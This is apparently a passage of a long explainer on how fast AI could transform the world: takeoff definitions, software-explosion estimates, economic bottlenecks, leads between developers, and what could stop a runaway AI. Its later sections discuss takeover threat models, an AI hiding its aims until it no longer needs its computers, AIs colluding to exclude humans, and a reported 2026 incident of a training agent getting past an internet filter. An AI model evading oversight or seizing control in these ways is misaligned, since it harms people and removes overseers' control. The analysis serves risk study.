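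The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used robots to help make robots since 2001, in factories that can run for up to 30 days without supervision. But people maintain those factories, and other companies supply many of the components, including the chips. The industry publishes no standard figure for the share of the work of making a robot that is done by other robots. Such a figure would have to include the work of every supplier, back to the mining of raw materials.

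## How long the whole sequence could take

Even if the number of robots doubles every year, it will take ten years to grow a thousandfold, however quickly their software was developed. Most estimates of how fast AI could transform the world cover only part of this sequence, usually the software. Writers who disagree about whether the change will be fast may also be timing different parts of the sequence.

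### Fast and slow takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries.

Christiano proposed a different test in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history, because output would grow by about 19 per cent a year, whereas the most recent doubling took 19 years. He expected a slow takeoff because an AI that could double the economy in a year should have somewhat weaker predecessors, which would already speed up growth a great deal.

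A takeoff can be fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's, or the reverse. Suppose an AI goes from human level to far beyond it in three days, but its plans require factories that take years to build. World output doubles over the next four years and doesn't double within a single year until year seven. This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition because the AI improved within days, but slow by Christiano's because output doubled over four years before it doubled in one. Now suppose AI takes thirty years to improve by the same amount, while governments keep it out of most industries. When they lift the ban, output doubles within a year, without first doubling over four years. Only Christiano's definition makes this takeoff fast.

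Bostrom's definition of takeoff measures how quickly the AI itself improves, which is the first part of the claim, so a forecast of a fast takeoff in his sense does not imply rapid manufacturing. Christiano's definition depends mostly on production.

### Years of progress in one year

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size of a software explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Their model starts when AI can do all AI research, and its results depend on three things: how much faster progress becomes at first, whether it then speeds up or slows down, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years' progress in that time at about 20 per cent.

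A "year of AI progress" here means the recent yearly gain from better software and more computing power combined. If software accounts for half of that gain, three years of AI progress require six years' worth of software improvements. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of AI systems that a fixed stock of chips can run has recently more than tripled each year. In its example, three years of that growth in a single year would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million.

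The limit on software is the most speculative input, estimated from interviews about how far AI could exceed the efficiency of the human brain. In the discussion of the paper, a co-author accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a faster course. A fictional American company has AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*, by the campaign group Center for AI Policy, describes the stage in which automated research makes years of progress in weeks. Physical expansion takes longer. In one of the scenario's two endings, robot-run industry fills the special economic zones that governments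 have set aside for it by about 2030.

The scenario's self-assessment in February 2026 found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario allowed 23 months to develop a superhuman programmer. At 65 per cent of that pace, development would take 35 months and finish in about March 2028. But the assessment covers only progress before the takeoff, and it ends before most of the acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic. The claim that superintelligence would follow the superhuman programmer within about nine months remains untested.

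### The warning of September 2026

In September 2026 more than twenty researchers published a joint paper on the subject. They included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

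Chan and colleagues first estimate how large an automated research staff could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person up to a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models.

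They then use Jones's equation for research to calculate how quickly progress would speed up after full automation. They set λ, the effect of adding researchers, to 1.40 and β, how quickly ideas get harder to find, to 1.01. The first doubling of software efficiency would take four and a half months, as it does now, and each later doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

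With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume the gain is less than twofold because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. In the table, λ varies while r, the ratio λ ÷ β, stays at the paper's value of about 1.4.

| λ | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4, as in the paper | 17 months | 370-fold |
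| 1.0 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.6 | 37 months | about a million-fold |

The same r can therefore imply a wait of either one and a half years or three. With the lowest λ, software would also have to improve about a million-fold, and it might reach its limits first. However, the calculation could overestimate the wait, because it starts from today's pace of progress, and millions of automated researchers might increase that pace immediately.

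Chan and colleagues consider an explosion uncertain, and Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, sums up their view as "far from certain". Their values come from Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, and in two of them the 90 per cent range for r extends below 1, where progress would fade. They find the evidence on computing bottlenecks mixed, and say they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would delay AI progress. They say today's productivity gains are too small to trigger an explosion, though gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

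The paper is a considered judgement by people with access to unusual information, but it does not independently confirm the earlier forecasts, because Davidson and Eth helped write it and it relies on the same kind of historical data. Its calculation also covers only software. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology in general, because progress could be limited by experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation.

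### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They estimated that the total amount of thinking done by AI was growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Once the two are similar in size, total research effort should rise very steeply. They expect rapid technological development even without a software feedback loop, and even if companies soon stop adding computing power.

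If human research effort would otherwise grow by 4 per cent a year, the next hundred years would contain as much research as about 1,240 years at today's level. To fit that into ten years, research effort would have to average 124 times today's. There are about 10 million scientists in the world, so AI would have to do the work of more than a billion. If duplicated work means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress only 1.5 times, the required effort is about 470 times today's, equivalent to the work of almost 5 billion scientists.

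Those numbers are not absurd, given Chan and colleagues' estimate of up to 200 million AI researchers at a single company with today's chips. But the calculation counts only the research labour in a century of progress, which also required many experiments, trials and building projects. A billion AI scientists would have to share the world's existing laboratories until someone built more, so mathematics could advance by a century in a decade while medicine advanced by much less.

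### Weak links

80,000 Hours divides the people who have thought most about the question into two camps. One expects a software explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. The other expects software, technology and industry to accelerate together over 5 to 20 years, mainly through chips and robots. The second camp includes many economists, some of whom expect even slower change.

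Their main reason is that production consists of many tasks that depend on one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat each task as essential, so the tasks that improve least limit the total. Suppose that thinking accounts for a third of an economy's costs and physical work for the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, total output is

1 ÷ (1/(3x) + 2/(3y))

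where x is productivity at thinking and y is productivity at physical work, both starting at 1.

| Productivity at thinking | Productivity at physical work | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1.50 |
| Infinite | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Infinitely productive thinking raises output by only 50 per cent, a smaller gain than from doubling productivity at both tasks. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 20 per cent. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so by the same formula, making it infinitely productive would raise total output by less than 1 per cent.

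Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, which rises slowly from 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if machines improve as they have across American business since 1950. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income in that simulation becomes infinite around 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises a related article by Jones, who accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

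The simulations depend on how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, which nobody has recorded directly. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". They also describe the draft as preliminary. Another problem is that the fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate.

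Critics also reply that the formula assumes people who used to do the thinking do nothing else afterwards. If they all moved to physical work and had the tools for it, output in the example would rise to 2.25 instead of 1.5. Even then, the gain would be limited until machines could do physical work as well.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on the blog Bayesian Investor, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040 because it expects automation sooner than Jones does. The disagreement is more about timing than economics, since growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do every task. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that most objections to explosive growth amount to doubts about whether sufficiently independent robots are possible. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between the two groups'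 forecasts largely to how seriously they take weak links.

AI could be dangerous even if economic growth stays slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring forward its dangers. An AI has to improve every stage of car-making to produce more cars, but it can stop production by damaging just one. Weak links are therefore a better argument against a rapid rise in manufacturing than against rapid harm.

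### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to expect slow change. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate stages. Even if invention is fast, people and organisations need time to change how they work, so they expect the economic effects to take decades.

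Their main example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. They had to learn what electricity made possible, rebuild their factories and retrain their workers.

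AI may spread faster, because a company can start using a new model without rebuilding anything. 80,000 Hours expects digital workers to "drop into existing jobs". Hospitals, power companies and governments are likely to be slower, since they have to answer for mistakes and often need permission to change their procedures. But AI companies have adopted their own products very quickly, as their figures for AI-written code show, and Chan and colleagues note that these companies can use each improved system in research almost immediately. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore do little to stop a software explosion.

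An AI acting on its own would not have to wait for people to adopt it, but it would still need suppliers to accept its orders and officials to approve its buildings, at least until it could do without them. Slow institutions could therefore delay its takeover of resource acquisition and manufacturing even if nobody meant to resist.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. Both groups accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can do, and that if companies built and deployed a system with those abilities soon, it would not be normal. They disagree mainly about whether that will happen soon.

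### What surveyed experts think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey with a direct question about an intelligence explosion. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some were asked about the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within less than five years. The typical answer, which 80,000 Hours cites, was a 40 to 60 per cent chance that the argument is "broadly correct".

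The researchers also estimated how soon machines would become vastly better than people at all professions, once machines could do every task as well as people. The typical researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that this would take no more than two years. This is compatible with the answers to the first question, which concerned the speed of technological progress rather than ability at every profession. 80,000 Hours considers the 10 per cent estimate too low. The researchers answered before reasoning models appeared and before agents wrote most of the code at AI companies.

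Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a much smaller survey from 2025. Of the 25 AI experts questioned, 23 thought that an intelligence explosion could follow if AI took over AI research, and 20 called the risk "severe and urgent". The first result is weak because even someone who gives an explosion a 5 per cent chance can agree that it "could" happen. Neither survey covered how long an AI would need to design and manufacture new technology, so neither measures expert opinion on the compound claim.

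### From software to factories

The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts when AI can do all AI research and adds up the time for software, design and manufacturing as consecutive stages. The last stage is the growth from 5 million robots to 5 billion.

| Stage | Quick | Middling | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: AI becomes far better than people | 3 months | 1.4 years | 10 years |
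| Design: new machines developed and tested | 3 months | 3 years | 12 years |
| First factory, with its supplies | 6 months | 2 years | 4.4 years |
| **Total to the first factory** | **1 year** | **6.4 years** | **26 years** |
| Longest stage so far | First factory | Design | Design |
| Ten doublings in the number of robots | 5 years | 11 years | 50 years |
| **Total to 5 billion robots** | **6 years** | **17 years** | **76 years** |
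| Longest stage overall | Doublings, 83% of the total | Doublings, 63% | Doublings, 65% |

The quick software time is the shortest that 80,000 Hours gives for the first camp. The middling time is Chan and colleagues' 17 months, and the slow time applies if progress never accelerates much. For design, the quick time is four rounds of laboratory tests lasting three weeks each. The middling time is for a technology that would normally take thirty years to develop, as modern chip lithography did, but is developed ten times faster, the same speedup as a century of progress in a decade. The slow time is how long a drug typically takes to develop.

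Most factories take at least a year to build. The quick column is based on the assumption that AI could halve this for the first factory, while the slow column uses the average time to plan and build a mine. The number of robots doubles every six months in the quick column and every five years in the slow one. In the medium column, the first doubling takes two years and later doublings are faster as costs fall.

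Most of the debate is about the software stage, but it makes up only 4 per cent of the quick total. If it were instantaneous, the total would fall from 6 years to 5 years and 9 months. Faster software could shorten the later stages by producing better designs and better-run factories, but the quick column is already based on that assumption.

The stages could also overlap. An AI might order machinery while its software was still improving, or start converting car factories before it had finished designing the robots. Even if all the stages ran at the same time, the sequence would take at least as long as its longest stage, which is 5, 11 or 50 years depending on the case. Overlap could therefore save at most a year in the quick case and 26 years in the slow one.

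Whether an AI needs 5 billion robots depends on its goal. A single factory might be enough to make a new weapon or a supply of drugs, and then the quick total would be about a year. That factory would still depend on outside suppliers, so it would not meet the compound claim's condition of working without human help. Replacing those suppliers takes most of the time. The columns also assume that nobody tries to stop the AI, although a six-year building programme would give people a long time to notice it.

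Molecular manufacturing could make the sequence much shorter. If an AI could go from ordering proteins to having self-copying machines in about a week, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, it would not need to build ordinary factories or wait for ten doublings of robots. The quick total would then be little more than the three months for software. The whole sequence could take weeks or months only with both a very fast improvement in software and a manufacturing method of this kind, which nobody has demonstrated.

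## Whether one AI could pull ahead of everyone else

The claim is that one AI could rapidly take over resource acquisition, manufacturing and design, but several companies are building AI at the same time and watching one another closely. If their systems improved together, the world might change very fast without any one of them taking over. For a single AI to do so, its lead would have to grow faster than rivals could copy its advances, and last long enough for the AI to use it.

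### The debate of 2008

Yudkowsky and Hanson, the economist who described growth as a series of steps, debated whether one AI could pull ahead for weeks on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Both thought AI might bring extremely fast growth. Yudkowsky expected it to happen inside one system, which would go "foom", while Hanson expected a whole economy of competing developers to speed up together.

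Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance, and why a similar plan should be more believable when it comes from a small team with an AI. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which invented the computer mouse and demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools for building better tools, and he knew remarkably early what they would look like. But the tools did not make his team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

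Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. Better computers helped Engelbart's team only a little and didn't change their brains, whereas an AI could redesign itself. Part of the dispute therefore depends on how strong the feedback loop is, which can be measured. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop in AI research is now a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

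Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AIs could share improvements. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs with different designs would store what they learned in incompatible forms, so neither could use the other's improvements. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards, which let developers share improvements.

Events have mostly supported Hanson's view on this point. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, which Google researchers described publicly in 2017. Yudkowsky was right that developers can't simply copy a skill from one model's parameters into a model with a different design. But they can train one model on text generated by another, so ordinary language serves as the common format he thought was missing.

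Yudkowsky predicted what AI would be made of better than Hanson did. He thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and on a few deep insights about it. Hanson thought it depended mostly on accumulated content, and he admired Cyc, a project in which people enter common-sense facts by hand. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Language models, which are built that way, have come much closer to human-level intelligence than Cyc did. But their data is largely text that people wrote, which fits Hanson's view that an AI would need to inherit a great deal of human knowledge.

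Hanson estimated that an AI would have to double its abilities about sixty times to go from insignificance to world domination. Twenty insights that each doubled its power would fall far short, because they would give only a millionfold gain. Yudkowsky answered that self-improvement didn't have to supply the whole increase. In his scenario, human programmers would spend years bringing the AI to a critical point, the AI would then improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold, and nanotechnology would provide the rest. His scenario for a single winner therefore depended heavily on molecular manufacturing.

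He also listed outcomes that his theory ruled out. In one, an AI that does little to modify itself is improved by its programmers until it is slightly smarter than a very clever person, and it keeps improving smoothly without an intelligence explosion. AI's progress so far looks like the beginning of that outcome, but it will count fully against his theory only if AI passes the human level in the same way.

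### What a six-month lead is worth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether a leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to overcome all opposition, depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would finish a week-long takeoff before the rival began, but a takeoff lasting decades would give the rival plenty of time to copy it.

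The size of the lead also depends on the kind of growth. In the table, the follower is always six months behind the leader. Both grow by 25 per cent every six months on the left and hyperbolically on the right, where the leader's curve reaches infinity after 24 months.

| Month | Leader, exponential | Follower | Ratio | Leader, hyperbolic | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
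| 12 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 4 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 21 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.25 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 23 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.25 | 24 | 3.4 | 7 |

If the leading AI is six months ahead of the follower and 1.25 times as capable, exponential growth keeps that ratio constant, while hyperbolic growth increases it. Ord therefore thinks recursive self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

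But growth has to level off somewhere. If the leader in the right-hand columns hits a ceiling at 24, the follower reaches the same level in month 29 and the lead is gone. The leader therefore has only a few months to turn better software into a lasting advantage. If its robots double in number once a year, it will have 1.4 times as many after six months, which is hardly enough to overpower its rivals. A cyberattack or a new weapon might not need more robots, so a short lead is more dangerous if the leader is willing to use force.

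A leader may also choose not to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to rule the world with them. An AI might not have the same reasons to hold back.

### Winning by growing

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could gain a decisive advantage without force, by growing to make up most of the world economy. If AI makes growth super-exponential and each economy's growth depends on its own size, the largest economy pulls away from the rest. This would not happen if every country grew exponentially at the same rate.

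Suppose two trading blocs produce 60 and 40 per cent of world output, don't trade with each other, and each have a growth rate that rises in proportion to their output. If the larger bloc starts out growing at 5 per cent a year, its share of world output reaches 67 per cent after ten years, 75 per cent after fifteen and 92 per cent after nineteen. In this model, a country with less than half of world output can't outgrow the rest of the world if all the other countries trade among themselves. The United States produces about a quarter, although Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise that above half.

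Trade and copying make it harder for a leader to pull ahead. No country makes everything it needs to produce advanced chips, so cutting off trade could greatly reduce the leader's own output for a while. Followers can also copy inventions that took the leader years to develop. Forethought gives the example of an American AI that instructs workers in German factories. The United States would own the AI, but the robots built there would be in Germany, where they could build more robots and engineers could take them apart to copy them. American companies would have a strong incentive to make such deals because most of the world's factories and manual workers are abroad.

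Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks a single company is less likely to do this, but still calls the possibility "strikingly plausible".

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to be much easier to keep once AIs have replaced human staff, because no employees would be left to leak them or spy. The commenter argues that even a small country with a head start of perhaps months could then outgrow everyone else. The secrecy argument is reasonable for software, but a customer could still learn about a robot's design by dismantling it. The commenter also assumes that nobody attacks the country or imposes a severe trade embargo, but a country that was visibly about to dominate the world would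 risk both.

### How large the gaps have been

OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead of its competitors for about a year after its release in March 2023. Leads have generally been much shorter since. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each held first place at some point between March 2024 and March 2025. The table shows some later changes of leader on METR's time horizon, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve completely, and on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks.

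| Measure | Date | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 1 hour |
| | August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3.6 hours |
| | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 5.3 hours |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 63% |
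| Artificial Analysis index | 7 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) and GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), tied | 53 |
| | 29 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 |

A model's large lead on one test can be brief. Claude Opus 5 scored about sixty times as high on ARC-AGI-3 as March's best model, but GPT-6 Astra doubled that score six weeks later.

Open models, which anyone can download, show how quickly others can catch up. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best models by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year. It also estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones on average. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46 on the Artificial Analysis index for its best open model, compared with 53 for the leaders at the start of the month.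 The scores don't show how many months behind that is.

These comparisons support Hanson's view that many developers would advance together, but they mainly cover models that companies have released. A company that stopped selling its best model and used it only for research could build a lead that would not appear in public rankings. OpenAI and Anthropic already use unreleased models internally. There are also few serious competitors, because the cost of chips has kept out the lone team that Hanson mocked and most of the large community he expected.

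"One AI" is ambiguous when a model can run as thousands of copies. If a company pulled ahead while using the same model throughout its business, that model might in effect have pulled ahead too. Ord warns that a single AI with harmful goals could deliberately corrupt every successor it helped to build. If rivals trained their own models on that AI's output, those models might also pick up some of its faults.

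### Who could stop it

An AI that is pulling ahead still depends on the companies that own the chips and buildings, the utilities that supply electricity, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much this dependence would help people stop it. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the intelligence explosion took two years instead of a week. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of.

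In 2026, AI developers showed that they can stop their own work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of trial-and-error training until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and soon afterwards paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

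These pauses worked because the company controlled the computers and had noticed a problem. They would be less useful against an AI that behaved well until it no longer needed those computers. The pauses were also voluntary and came after incidents instead of preventing them.

Local residents can slow the physical expansion. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. But a project refused in one place often just moves to another. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue, partly over its water use. The developer continued the project outside the city limits with a design that needed less water.

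Competition weakens all these brakes. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Google announced a new leading model within days of OpenAI's September pause. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't commit either country to stopping.

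Small gaps between developers make it harder for one AI to dominate, but they also discourage pausing. A two-week pause uses up about a twelfth of a six-month lead, but all of a two-week lead. Hanson suggested that rivals could buy shares in one another, so that each would mind less if another won. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, though this has not visibly slowed either developer.

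### Handing over control step by step

People might also give AI control gradually because it is profitable. Imagine a wholesaler whose AI recommends what to order while a human buyer approves each purchase. The AI is nearly always right, so the company lets it place small orders by itself. A competitor then lets its own AI place orders of any size and cuts its prices, and the wholesaler has to do the same to compete. After a few years it no longer employs any buyers. The owner can still legally switch the AI off, but nobody in the company knows the suppliers any more, so switching it off would mean closing the business.

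Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this process for whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI could fill most of these roles, governments and companies would have less reason to serve those interests. Some states that live on oil revenue already depend little on their citizens' taxes, and they often give citizens little say in government. This could happen without any AI escaping, hiding or defeating anyone, and many competing AIs could cause it as easily as one.

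Yudkowsky thought that even if no AI pulled ahead of the others, AIs together would outpace people and could easily agree to exclude slow humans who contributed nothing. Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing or killing humans would threaten those institutions. He thought people could then live well off what they owned, even if they did no useful work.

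Hanson identifies a real reason for restraint, but institutions can protect some groups and not others. European settlers in North America took a great deal of land from Indigenous peoples while largely respecting one another's land titles. Human owners would be safer if the AIs could not easily separate human property from their own, for example because people held shares in every company the AIs ran.

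People may also decide not to hand everything over to AI. Autopilots have flown airliners for most of each flight for decades, but regulators still require two pilots, although airlines would save money with one. This works because every airline has to follow the same rule. Without such a rule, a wholesaler that kept its human buyers would have to pay them while its competitors used AI instead.
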